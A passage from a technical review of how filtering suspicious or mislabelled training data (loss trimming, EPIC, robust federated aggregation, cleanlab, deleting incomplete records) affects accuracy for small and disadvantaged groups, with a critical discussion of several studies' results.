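The assumption that loss can separate mislabelled examples from rare ones fails in the worked example from the previous section, where a flipped label in group A and a correct label in group B's distinct region had the same loss.

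Their Theorem 4.2 extends the result from group averages to individual examples. It also assumes that the model's probabilities for a tampered and a legitimate example are independent and vary equally around their averages. If that variation is small enough compared with the gap between the averages, a tampered example has a higher loss than a legitimate one with high probability. For a 90% guarantee, the standard deviation must be below about 12% of the gap. With averages of 0.05 and 0.30, it must be below 0.03, which is a strict condition. The ordering may also hold under looser conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

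This matters most for methods that give extra weight to high-loss examples in the hope that they come from small groups. When the theorem's conditions hold, any loss threshold low enough to include the small group also includes nearly all the tampered examples, so both get the extra weight. The same problem appeared in the paper's experiments.

The theorem allows removing the highest-loss examples, and even favours it, because the tampered examples have the highest losses. But removing too many examples also removes correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples are tampered and that a small group of 100 correct examples has the next-highest losses. Trimming 1% of the data removes the tampered examples, and trimming 2% removes the small group as well. Shen and Sanghavi usually trim five percentage points more than the noise rate, which here would remove 600 examples, including the whole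 small group.

The theorem does not cover accidental errors, because they can occur in any group. In the worked example, the 30 wrong labels in B's distinct region matched the model's predictions and had low losses, so no cutoff on loss would have removed them before the correct ones. The theorem also excludes attackers who alter the image but not the label.

### A limit that remains with clean labels

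A small group can also do badly when every label is right, simply because the sample is finite. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a lower bound for this case. The bound concerns a ratio of error rates:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate outside group } b}{\max(\text{error rate inside group } b,\; c)}$$

The constant *c*, between 0 and 1, keeps the ratio from growing without bound as the error in group *b* approaches zero. Than proves that for any learning algorithm and any sample size *n*, there is a problem that has no label noise and has a perfect solution, but for which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

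The proof builds a problem that is deliberately hard:

1. Give everyone in group *b* the label 0.
2. Divide everyone else into at least 2*n* equally common cells, and give each cell a label by tossing a coin.
3. Draw *n* training examples. They fall into at most *n* cells, so at least half of the cells stay unseen.
4. In an unseen cell the learner can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. Its expected error outside group *b* is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
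5. The denominator of the ratio is never more than 1, so the expected ratio is at least 1/4 too.

The bound does not establish Than's conclusion that no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which is above 1/4, so a learner that made errors 25% of the time in both groups would satisfy the theorem with no disparity. But in this construction, it would have to make needless mistakes in group *b*, whose members all have the same label. A learner that gets group *b* entirely right has a ratio of at least 1/(4*c*), which is 5 when *c* is 0.05. Since *b* can be any share of the population, the hard part can be a small group.

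Than also argues that strict relative fairness can require exponentially many training examples. The proof does not support this either. Step 4 already gives an overall error of at least a quarter of the share of people outside *b*, at every sample size and whatever the value of *c*. Learning is slow because the labels are arbitrary, and requiring fairness does not make it slower. As in Feldman's example, knowing one cell's label does not help predict another's. Than lets the number of cells grow with the sample, so adding data never provides enough examples to cover them. A real small group with a consistent pattern of its own would be much easier to learn.

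### Information that can separate the two

Since the difficulty is a lack of evidence, a developer can sometimes get round it by collecting more, most directly by paying for more labels. In the worked example, the filter flagged 1,240 examples, of which 270 were correctly labelled. Suppose the developer asked five more people to label each flagged example, each with an independent 10% chance of error, and kept the majority answer. The majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time, so about 268 of the 270 correct labels would be kept. This would take 6,200 new labels, compared with 50,000 for relabelling the whole dataset five times. The 30 wrong labels that the filter missed would remain.

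Extra labels help only when their errors are independent. If the annotators all mistake cheetahs for jaguars, another opinion adds little. The same goes for arrest data, where a second record from the same police force has the same skew.

The labels of similar examples can serve as extra annotations if those examples share a true label. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, used this idea without measuring similarity directly. They split the training data in half and trained a network on the first half until it fitted every label. They then continued training on the second half only, and recorded when the network permanently stopped predicting each first-half example's given label. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly.

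A plausible reason is that the second half of the data contains many correctly labelled cases similar to a typical mislabelled example, and training on them overwrites the memorised error. The second half contains few or no cases similar to a rare example, so little in it contradicts what the network learned. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed at random, the speed of forgetting separated wrong labels from correct ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures from ordinary training on the first half scored between 0.58 and 0.90.

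This is some of the best evidence that a rule can tell the two apart, but it does not cover the hardest case, which is a wrong label in a rare group. In the synthetic test that included rare groups, Maini and colleagues put wrong labels only in the common ones. A mislabelled example in a rare group would have few similar examples with the right label, so the network would probably forget it as slowly as a correctly labelled one. Their theory, which covers linear models, also predicts that the model forgets rare examples if the second stage of training goes on long enough.

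The same ambiguity has appeared with other scores. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) measured how uncertain a network's predictions were throughout training. On average, uncertainty fell for correctly labelled skin-lesion images and stayed high for mislabelled ones. But the paper shows that uncertainty alone cannot reliably separate a harmless mole recorded as melanoma from a correctly labelled mole that is hard for the network to classify, so it adds a second signal.

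A filter can compare the training data with a small set of trusted, clean examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that the leading defences of this kind use between 10 and 1,000 trusted examples, usually with the same mix of groups as the training data. They expect these defences to keep deleting small groups because the trusted set will contain too few of their members. In the worked example, B's distinct region makes up 3% of the data, so a random trusted set of 10 would contain no examples from it 74% of the time, and a set of 100 would contain about three. A set with equal numbers from each group might solve the problem, but the researchers point out that it is hard to collect enough examples from small groups and to be sure that the set is clean.

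With group labels, a developer can also compare how often the recorded labels disagree with the model in each group. In the worked example, they disagree 10% of the time in group A and 34% of the time in group B. If the developer knows that the noise rate is 10% in both groups, the model must be wrong about 30% of group B, and deleting every record in B where the label and the model disagree would be a mistake. If the noise rate is unknown, the model could instead be right about everyone in B, and 34% of B's labels could be wrong. Group labels alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Checking a random 100 of B's labels against the truth would, since about 10 would be wrong in the first case and about 34 in the second.

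## What happened in experiments that removed suspicious examples?

Deleting correct examples from a small group does not necessarily hurt the model trained afterwards. The remaining examples may be enough to learn the group's pattern, or a model trained on all the data might not have learned it either. Two studies from before 2025, one of loss trimming and one of EPIC, measured the effect on the finished model. Both found harm to small groups, but it was smaller and less regular than a reader would expect from their main figures.

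### Loss trimming on records of people (2021)

Roh and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple model that scores a person by a weighted sum of their features. They used COMPAS (5,278 defendants), AdultCensus (43,131 people whose income level the model predicts) and 3,200 synthetic points, and grouped people by gender in the two real datasets. They corrupted 10% of the training labels with one of two attacks. The unrestricted attack flips the labels that lower the model's accuracy most. The single-group attack flips labels only in the group where doing so lowers overall accuracy most. They trained on each corrupted dataset with and without trimming and averaged results over five runs.

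Their case against trimming rests on COMPAS under the unrestricted attack, where accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.6% while the equalized-odds gap grew by 2.2 points. The full set of results, in points, is more mixed:

| Data | Attack | Equalized-odds gap, without → with trimming | Demographic-parity gap, without → with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Unrestricted | 55.7 → 42.4 | 40.0 → 38.0 |
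| Synthetic | Single-group | 40.5 → 31.5 | 30.0 → 28.7 |
| COMPAS | Unrestricted | 12.3 → 14.5 | 9.3 → 9.4 |
| COMPAS | Single-group | 66.8 → 57.3 | 64.8 → 54.7 |
| AdultCensus | Unrestricted | 7.0 → 8.7 | 7.3 → 9.2 |
| AdultCensus | Single-group | 9.5 → 14.4 | 12.7 → 10.5 |

Trimming narrowed the gap in seven of the twelve comparisons and widened it in five. The largest changes in the table were all reductions. Of the five increases, one was a tenth of a point, and three were about two points in comparisons where results varied between runs by roughly two or three points. Only the equalized-odds gap on AdultCensus under the single-group attack grew by clearly more than the variation between runs (4.9 points, against 2.3).

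It makes sense that trimming often helped under the single-group attack. If an attacker flips 10% of all labels, all of them in a group that supplies a third of the data, 30% of that group's labels are wrong. The attack causes much of the resulting gap, so a filter that catches even some of the flipped labels mostly helps the group that was hurt most.

A filter can do little damage on the synthetic data. Roh and colleagues drew each point's features according to its label, then assigned its group from the features alone. Two points with the same features therefore have the same chance of a positive label, whichever group they belong to. Unlike group B in the worked example, neither group has an exception of its own that a filter could delete.

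The accuracy figures for COMPAS are a bigger worry. Slightly fewer than half of the defendants were recorded as reoffending, so a rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for everyone would be right about 53% of the time. The model without trimming did worse than that, and the model with trimming did about the same. A method that had extra clean data reached 62%. AdultCensus has a similar problem. About three quarters of the people in it have the lower income, and the untrimmed models were about 75% accurate. A rule that gives everyone the same answer has no gap on either measure, so a gap can open just because a nearly useless model starts to use people's features. The noise was also deliberately harsh. The unrestricted attack picks the most damaging 10% of labels, and ordinary clerical errors would do much less harm.

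The experiment is also a weak test of the mechanism. In the worked example, a filter did harm only when the final model could learn something that the filtering model could not. Here, one logistic regression model both picked the examples to drop and made the final predictions, which leaves little room for such a difference, although dropping examples can still move the model's boundary. Roh and colleagues also do not report how many examples trimming removed from each set of people, so the link between the high loss of the smallest COMPAS set and the wider gap is an inference.

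The design does isolate the effect of trimming, since the data, the model and the flipped labels were the same with and without it. Trimming sometimes widened a gap and sometimes narrowed it, depending heavily on where the wrong labels were. The paper's own remedy, which limits how unevenly the filter can select from each group, shrank the gaps much further.

### Removing isolated images (2024)

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIC, the filter that drops training images whose gradients few others share, on two datasets. They used ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water, and the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Only 1.2% of the pictures, fewer than 60, show water birds on land. CelebA has 162,770 celebrity portraits, and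 the task is to predict whether the person's hair is blond. Blond men make up 0.9% of the portraits. The main experiments used a random tenth of CelebA, with about 150 blond men.

They then planted tampered images making up 1% or 2% of the training set. In the backdoor attack, the attacker puts a small white square in the corner of an image and gives it the wrong label, so that the model will misclassify any image with that square. In a second attack, the attacker flips labels to hurt one chosen group. In a third, the attacker keeps the labels correct but alters the images slightly, so that the model misclassifies a few chosen test images.

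By the end of training, EPIC had removed most of the water birds on land and nearly all of the planted images. Land birds on water, the second-rarest group in Waterbirds (3.8% of images), lost a smaller share, and the common groups lost much less. The pattern was the same for blond men in CelebA.

To measure how the removals affected accuracy, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran each experiment in three versions. The "standard" version ran EPIC as designed, the "ideal" version prevented it from removing any images from the under-represented groups, and the "worst" version made it remove those images as early as possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation.

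| Data and attack | Small groups protected ("ideal") | EPIC as designed ("standard") | Small groups removed early ("worst") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 50.7 ± 6.9 |
| Waterbirds, flipped labels | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 7.3 |
| Waterbirds, altered pictures | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 44.3 ± 8.3 |
| CelebA, 10% sample, backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 |
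| CelebA, 20% sample, backdoor | 52.3 ± 1.6 | 43.1 ± 5.5 | 32.3 ± 2.7 |
| CelebA, 50% sample, backdoor | 50.3 ± 1.9 | 46.4 ± 2.8 | 32.0 ± 0.8 |
| CelebA, all images, backdoor | 45.9 ± 5.8 | 43.6 ± 3.0 | 37.7 ± 3.8 |

On the 10% sample of CelebA, the removals lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by 14.3 points. Overall accuracy was 93.9% with protection and 94.0% without it, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the loss. If blond men are 0.9% of the test images too, a 14-point loss among them lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.13 points. Protecting the small groups did not help the attacker, since the backdoor worked on fewer than 1% of test images in every version.

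The Waterbirds evidence is weaker. Protection did better under all three attacks, but only by 3 to 7 points, and the standard version's results varied by 3 to 8 points between runs. With twice as many backdoored images, the advantage was only 0.3 points. The row for altered pictures is also hard to interpret because the images planted in that attack were altered photographs of water birds on land, so removing the attacker's images was nearly the same as removing the rare group's.

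On CelebA, the advantage of protection fell from 14.3 points to 9.2, then 3.9, then 2.3 as the sample grew from a tenth of the dataset to all of it. About 9 of the 12 points lost came from the protected version doing worse, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues do not explain. Only about 3 came from EPIC as designed doing better. One would expect some improvement there, since the full dataset has about 1,500 blond men and each of their pictures is more likely to have others like it. It is therefore unclear whether the larger dataset made the filter much gentler.

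The three versions also don't show whether the small group would have done better with no filter, because they all use EPIC. They isolate the effect of losing the group's images while the filter goes on removing everything else. The closest thing to a baseline is an appendix experiment on the full CelebA dataset, where models with no defence had worst-group accuracies between 41% and 47% under the label-flipping attack. EPIC as designed scored 43.6% on the same data under the backdoor attack. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that on the full dataset EPIC did little to lower worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training, which already misclassified more than half of that group.

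The experiments may understate the harm in one respect. For each run, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues kept the model version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels. A developer without those labels would more likely keep the version with the highest average accuracy, and could end up with lower accuracy for the small group than any in the table.

### Filtering contributions in place of examples

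In federated learning, many users or institutions train a model on their own data and send only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them. The server cannot inspect the examples, so its defences work on the changes. The usual method, federated averaging, takes the mean of the changes, which a single malicious participant can shift by any amount. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a method less sensitive to extreme values.

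Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 users, ten of whom took part in each round. They compared three defences with plain averaging. The median defence takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest of the ten values and averages the other six. SparseFed changes only the 400,000 parameters that receive the largest updates in each step, which is less than 5% of them. Unlike the EPIC experiments, this comparison has an undefended baseline:

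| Defence | Drop in worst-group accuracy (points) | Drop in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, with momentum | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, with momentum, small groups held by 10% of users | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

(Momentum carries part of each update over into the next.) The effect is clearest with the median, where overall accuracy did not fall but the worst-off group lost about 24 points. The SparseFed figures vary so much between runs that they support little beyond the direction of the effect. The last row fits the idea that a defence does more harm when only a few users hold the small group's data, because those users' changes then look unusual. But the spread in that row is more than 20 points, so the result could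 easily be chance.

A defence can also help a small class when an attack has badly damaged the undefended model. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tests a framework for banks and hospitals. With plain averaging, attacks cut the F1 score on the minority class from 0.722 to 0.030. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Under attack, robust aggregation raised that score to 0.393, recovering about half of the loss, and raised overall accuracy from 67.7% to 76.7%. In the simulations by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, the undefended model still worked, so the defence could make it worse. Its worst-group accuracy must have been at least 55% to fall by 55 points.

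The conflict is more direct when the server also uses a fairness scheme. One such scheme multiplies each participant's contribution by its loss raised to a power *q*, so participants for whom the model performs badly count for more. With *q* = 1, a hospital with a loss of 2 gets four times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5. *FUSE* (2026) points out that a common defence, which screens out unusually large updates, then suppresses the participants the scheme is meant to protect.

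It is unclear how far these simulations apply to real consortia. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which examines natural splits of data between hospitals, notes that standard tests use 20 to 100 artificial participants. Some defences cannot run at realistic sizes. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least 2*f* + 3 participants to tolerate *f* bad ones, so it needs five hospitals to tolerate one faulty one and cannot protect a group of four. If the server weights each hospital by its number of patients, the limit depends on shares of the data instead, so the other hospitals may be unable to outweigh a very large one.

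### Newer models and larger datasets

The 2025 benchmark of medical images by Ma and colleagues comes closest to a repeat with a stronger design. It uses ResNet-50, a deeper network than ResNet-18, to compare ordinary training with Co-teaching, which trains on low-loss examples. Its small groups are rare diagnoses and tissue types, and it has no breakdown by sex, age or race.

Ma and colleagues' most useful experiment varies class size. They started with PathMNIST, a set of about 107,000 images of tissue from colorectal cancer in nine classes of roughly equal size, and made a second version in which the class sizes shrink step by step until the largest has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They corrupted 20% of the labels in both versions, with the chance of an error depending on the image. In the balanced version, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. In the unbalanced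 version, it still did better overall but did worse on the small classes. Class size is the most likely reason for the difference, since the images came from the same source. CDR, a method that keeps every example and limits how far the network's parameters adapt to wrong labels, beat ordinary training in every class of both versions.

| Images | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Where Co-teaching helped or failed |
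|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, equal classes | 20%, artificial | 86.0% | 90.5% | Better in every class |
| Tissue, unequal classes | 20%, artificial | 82.5% | 87.6% | Worse on the small classes |
| Skin lesions | 20%, artificial | 80.0% | 73.1% | Worse in most classes except the largest |
| Skin lesions | 50%, artificial | 55.4% | 65.7% | Worse in most classes except the largest |
| Retinas (DRTiD) | Real | 46.4% | 38.3% | Failed on the last two of five grades |
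| Retinas (Kaggle DR+) | Real | 65.6% | 62.4% | Failed on every grade except the first |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Real | 37.1% | 35.3% | Better only in the largest class |

The accuracy figures are averages over the last five passes through the data. In the skin lesion rows, Co-teaching raised overall accuracy by 10 points at 50% noise, but the gain came from the largest class, and most classes got worse.

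The real-noise rows matter because nobody chose the errors for the experiment. In DRTiD, community health workers supplied the noisy labels and an expert consensus supplied the correct ones. The two grades on which Co-teaching failed are the most severe stages of diabetic eye disease. In CheXpert, software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. CheXpert is far larger, with 224,316 X-rays before the researchers removed those showing several conditions, but results on its small classes were still poor. Low-loss selection also needs a noise rate, which is usually unknown for real data.

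Another recent paper, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, reports large gains from filtering. It tested pretrained image models with more modern designs, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. It also included a control that the older studies lack. The control was to retrain after removing the same number of images at random. Removing the flagged images raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average, while random removal changed it by less than 2 points either way. So the gain came from which images the filter removed. On clean labels, the filter removed at most 1.2% of the images and accuracy barely changed.

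These results don't conflict with the medical ones, because most of these image benchmarks have classes of equal size and the accuracies are averages. Even so, on a 100-class dataset with labels from human annotators, the filter caught 54% of the errors that confused unrelated classes but only 28% of those that confused similar ones. It would miss a larger share of the errors in a group whose errors are mostly subtle, such as a rare species recorded as its close relative.

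Filtering can also fail to help any group, or appear to fail. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tests a model that predicts which of 870,514 apps Google will remove from its store. Three detectors flagged apps with suspicious labels, but deleting flagged apps did not improve the model's test results, whichever ones were deleted. Deleting the 7,598 apps that all three flagged made almost no difference. Deleting the 264,694 that one detector flagged, nearly a third of the data, lowered the model's AUC from about 0.79 to 0.77. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random removed app above a random surviving one.) The test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, so we can't tell from this experiment whether filtering helped a small group or the model overall.

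A filter built for privacy produced the same pattern as EPIC. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) studies a training method that limits how much a model reveals about any one example, and a filter that removes examples that would leak too much. The researchers coloured images of handwritten digits so that most even digits were one colour and most odd digits the other, leaving a minority of each class in the opposite colour. The filter marked more of the minority images for removal, and accuracy on the minority fell further. The researchers argue that this is close to unavoidable. They planted a test image in the training data and measured how reliably an auditor could detect its presence from the finished model. On their scale, where zero means no detectable leak, a minority image scored 1.145 and a majority image 0.043. The minority was a quarter of each class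 at that setting, so a model can memorise a group's members more even when the group is not tiny.

Deleting data can improve results for small groups when the deletions come mostly from other groups. *RCAP* (2026) reduces the computation needed for training by using only part of the data, selected with each example's class in mind. Even after discarding 90% of the data, it achieved higher worst-group accuracy on ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA than training on everything. It removes examples mostly from large classes and keeps most or all examples from small ones, which leaves the classes closer to equal in size. It isn't designed to find wrong labels, so it would keep a small class's mislabeled examples along with its correct ones.

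## Do everyday data-cleaning tools hurt disadvantaged groups?

Most of the experiments described so far used images, and the researchers added many of the errors themselves. A lender or an employer usually trains on a table of records about people and cleans it with a few standard tools that fill in blanks, replace extreme values and correct labels that look wrong. These tools sometimes widen the gap between groups and sometimes narrow it, depending on the tool and how the gap is measured.

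Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. They trained and evaluated 26,400 models on five public datasets, without adding any errors to the data.

### The data, the tools and the tests

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Privileged / disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdultCensus | 48,844 | Income above $50,000 | Men / women; white / non-white |
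| Folk (California census, 2018) | 378,817 | Income above $50,000 | Men / women; white / non-white |
| Credit | 150,000 | Good credit | Over 30 / younger |
| German | 1,000 | Good credit | Over 25 / younger |
| Heart | 70,000 | Heart disease, as grounds for priority care | Men / women |

The disadvantaged group here is the one that tends to face discrimination in the kind of decision being made, so it isn't necessarily small. The positive label is always the outcome a person would want.

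The researchers chose tools that are common in practice:

- For missing values, the detector flags any record with a blank field. The repair fills the blank with the column's mean, median or most common value. In a column of categories it can also insert a "dummy" value that just marks the field as blank.
- For outliers there are three detectors. The first flags numbers more than three standard deviations from the column's mean. The interquartile rule takes the range that holds the middle half of the column and flags numbers more than 1.5 times its width beyond either end. The third, an isolation forest, flags about 1% of whole records. The repair replaces outlying numbers with the column's mean, median or most common value.
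- For label errors, the detector is cleanlab, a software library that implements confident learning, with logistic regression making the predictions. The repair flips every flagged label.

A configuration is one combination of dataset, type of model, detector and repair. For each configuration, Guha and colleagues drew up to 15,000 records, split them into training and test data, and trained five models. They did this 20 times, which gave 100 scores with the repair and 100 without it. They then used a paired t-test to determine whether the repair widened each gap, narrowed it or made no significant difference, with a 5% threshold tightened to allow for the number of tests.

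They built on a benchmark called CleanML and found a bug in it that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning technique. After fixing the bug, they ran the whole study twice and got the same results.

The tests measured how often a gap changed, but not by how much. The researchers repaired missing values and outliers in the test data too, so those results reflect how a company would use cleaning, on new applicants as well as old records. They left the test labels as recorded because flipping them would have made the results impossible to compare with those of the other experiments.

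### Whose records the tools flag

Only missing values were clearly more common in disadvantaged groups, which had more incomplete records in four of six comparisons. The heart dataset has no missing values. In an earlier version of the paper, Guha and colleagues also found 17 columns where the groups differed significantly in missing values, and the disadvantaged group had more in 14 of them.

Which group had more outliers often depended on the outlier rule. The tools also flagged as many as 51% of one group's records.

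Cleanlab flagged the privileged group's labels more often in four of six comparisons. In the heart data, 57.7% of the labels it flagged for men were suspected false positives (records that wrongly give the favourable label), compared with 52.2% for women.

Guha and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. Errors may be equally common in every group, or they may be more common in some groups but go undetected because the detectors recognise only the kinds of error that occur in the majority. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, and point out that blank fields, the only errors no detector can miss, were also the only ones whose frequency differed clearly between groups. Deciding between the two explanations would require a dataset with verified labels.

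Their preferred reading has a problem, at least for labels. Suppose there are two possible labels, a share *e* of a group's labels is wrong at random, and the model errs on a share *m* of the group. A filter that flags every record where the label and the model disagree then flags $e + m(1-2e)$ of the group. When fewer than half the labels are wrong, the flagged share rises with *m*. So a filter that misses many of a group's wrong labels will also flag many of its correct ones. In the worked example, the filter missed 30% of the wrong labels in group B but flagged 34% of B's records, against 10% of A's. Cleanlab's rule is more elaborate, but a low flag rate in the disadvantaged group is still easier to explain if the model errs less often there.

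Everyday data-cleaning tools can hurt disadvantaged groups. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) calculates that in AdultCensus, the share of women earning over $50,000 is about 19 percentage points lower than the share of men. A model that predicts a low income for nearly every woman will rarely be wrong about women, but it will do very badly on the few who earn more. Its overall error is then lower for women than for men even though its recall is worse, so a filter that flags the model's errors will flag less of the women's data.

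### What the repairs did to the gaps

The table gives the share of configurations in which a repair significantly widened or narrowed each gap. In the rest, the change was not significant. "One attribute" compares groups by sex, race or age alone. "Two attributes" compares the people privileged on both counts with those disadvantaged on both, such as white men with Black women, and leaves out everyone in between. (The credit dataset has only one usable attribute, so it drops out of those rows.)

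| Repair | Groups | Configurations | Equal-opportunity gap: wider / narrower | Predictive-parity gap: wider / narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | One attribute | 108 | 37.0% / 14.8% | 22.2% / 30.6% |
| Filling in missing values | Two attributes | 54 | 22.2% / 27.8% | 5.6% / 51.9% |
| Replacing outliers | One attribute | 189 | 48.7% / 3.7% | 23.8% / 14.8% |
| Replacing outliers | Two attributes | 108 | 33.3% / 0.9% | 16.7% / 21.3% |
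| Flipping suspected labels | One attribute | 21 | 4.8% / 81.0% | 47.6% / 33.3% |
| Flipping suspected labels | Two attributes | 12 | 0% / 100% | 66.7% / 33.3% |

Replacing outliers has the worst record. It widened the recall gap between single-attribute groups in nearly half of the configurations and almost never narrowed it. It also lowered accuracy in 47.6% of them. The interquartile rule reduced fairness most often, in 50% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the isolation forest and 25% for the standard-deviation rule. Guha and colleagues think this is because the rule wrongly flags so many records. For example, if more than three quarters of the people in a column have a value of zero and the rest have positive values, as might happen with capital gains, the interquartile range is zero. The rule then flags everyone with a value above zero, and replacing those values can erase real differences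 between people.

Flipping labels had the opposite effect on recall, narrowing the gap in 17 of 21 configurations. It also raised accuracy in 13. These configurations are few and not independent, since they combine seven dataset-attribute pairs with three types of model and all rely on one detector. The predictive-parity gap more often widened than narrowed, so a lender concerned about precision and an applicant concerned about being wrongly refused would judge the same repair differently.

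Guha and colleagues interpret their results as label repair helping the disadvantaged group, but the counts don't show whether recall rose in that group or fell in the privileged group. Either change could close the recall gap. In the heart data, for example, cleanlab suspected relatively more false positives among men's labels. Flipping those labels to negative trains the model to give priority to fewer men, which could close the gap without helping any women.

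The researchers' explanation of their missing-value results has a similar problem. Filling in missing values tended to narrow the precision gap and widen the recall gap. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model selects similar proportions of both groups but misses more deserving people in one of them. But two groups can have equal precision and very different selection rates. The lender in the first section had 90% precision in both groups while approving 50% of one and 20% of the other.

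The results for missing values reverse for people disadvantaged on two counts, such as sex and race. Filling in missing values was about nine times as likely to narrow the precision gap as to widen it, and slightly more likely to narrow the recall gap than to widen it. Part of the reversal may come from excluding the credit data and everyone disadvantaged on only one count. Still, a developer who checked sex and race only separately could reject a repair that helps Black women.

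Guha and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. In their single-attribute results, added up across both measures, cleaning widened a gap in 212 of 636 comparisons and narrowed one in 108. These comparisons are heavily weighted towards outliers, because the researchers tried nine combinations of detector and repair for outliers and only one for labels. Without the outlier repairs, cleaning widened a gap in 75 comparisons and narrowed one in 73. The paper therefore gives good reason to distrust outlier replacement, but much weaker reason to think that cleaning in general hurts disadvantaged groups.

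### Repairing a record is different from removing it

The repairs in this study keep every suspicious record. They replace outliers with new values and flip labels suspected of being wrong, so the study does not test whether removing records that look wrong causes harm.

Flipping a label could do more damage than deleting the example if the detector is wrong, because flipping turns a correct label into an error, while deletion only removes it. In the worked example, suppose the developer acts on only 1,000 of the 1,240 flagged examples, chosen at random. Deleting them leaves accuracy in B at about 88%, as calculated earlier. Flipping them leaves B's distinct region with about 52 correct labels and 248 wrong ones, and accuracy in B is then about 74%.

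The 81% figure is notable because label repair used the riskier operation and still mostly narrowed the recall gap. This suggests that cleanlab did not systematically overwrite correct labels in the disadvantaged groups of these datasets, or did not do so enough to matter for this measure.

Guha and colleagues used deletion as their baseline. Most models can't handle blank fields, so for the "uncleaned" version they dropped incomplete records from the training data. They filled in blanks in the test data with simple values, because a company has to give every applicant an answer. Filling in blanks in the training data gave a wider recall gap than deletion in 40 of 108 configurations (the 37.0% in the table) and a narrower one in 16, so when the two differed, deletion usually did less harm on this measure.

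This is limited evidence against the simple claim that removal causes the harm. The repair did better than deletion on precision, by 33 configurations to 24, and it did better on both measures for people disadvantaged in two ways. Deleting incomplete records also differs from loss trimming because it doesn't depend on the model's loss, so correct examples from a small group are not at risk merely because their pattern is unfamiliar to the model. Their risk depends on who leaves blanks and why.

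### Should a developer delete incomplete records?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argued in 2019 against deleting incomplete records, as developers usually do, because they concluded that these records are fairer than the rest. They compared groups within the complete and incomplete records of AdultCensus, COMPAS and the Titanic passenger data. In all six comparisons, the gap in favourable outcomes was smaller among the incomplete records. In AdultCensus, for instance, the shares of men and women earning over $50,000 differed by 20 percentage points among complete records and 11 among incomplete ones.

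Two later papers dispute this reading. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, object that fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of a row of data. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques on fairness*, suggest that the incomplete records may just contain a larger share of people, from both groups, with a low chance of the favourable outcome. Lower success rates can shrink the gap between groups even when the ratio between them stays the same. For example, rates of 5% and 10% differ by 5 points, while 20% and 40% differ by 20.

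In a more relevant test in the 2019 paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained decision trees, which can handle blanks directly, with and without the incomplete records. Including them gave a smaller demographic-parity gap in four of the six comparisons, but every difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In AdultCensus, the two gaps between men and women were 18.7 and 18.9 points. The test doesn't show an effect in either direction, which is unsurprising when only 7.4% of the records are incomplete.

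Larger studies have since created more blanks on purpose. They disagree, and the reasons for the disagreement are useful.

Arif Khan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, blanked out fields in 30% of the records in seven datasets and ran 29,736 experiments comparing 15 ways of handling the missing values. They strongly advise against deletion ("Do not drop your nulls!"), and their evidence on prediction quality is good. In a dataset of 952 people used to predict diabetes, deletion lowered the F1 score by as much as 0.1 and made predictions less stable when the researchers retrained the model on slightly different samples.

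The researchers found little evidence that deletion widens gaps. Across their experiments, the correlation between using deletion and the size of the recall gap was close to zero, between about −0.02 and 0.03. On a bank's marketing data, deletion narrowed the gap in some settings. They explain that they had simulated people from disadvantaged groups withholding information that would count against them, so deleting those records can make the group look better in the training data.

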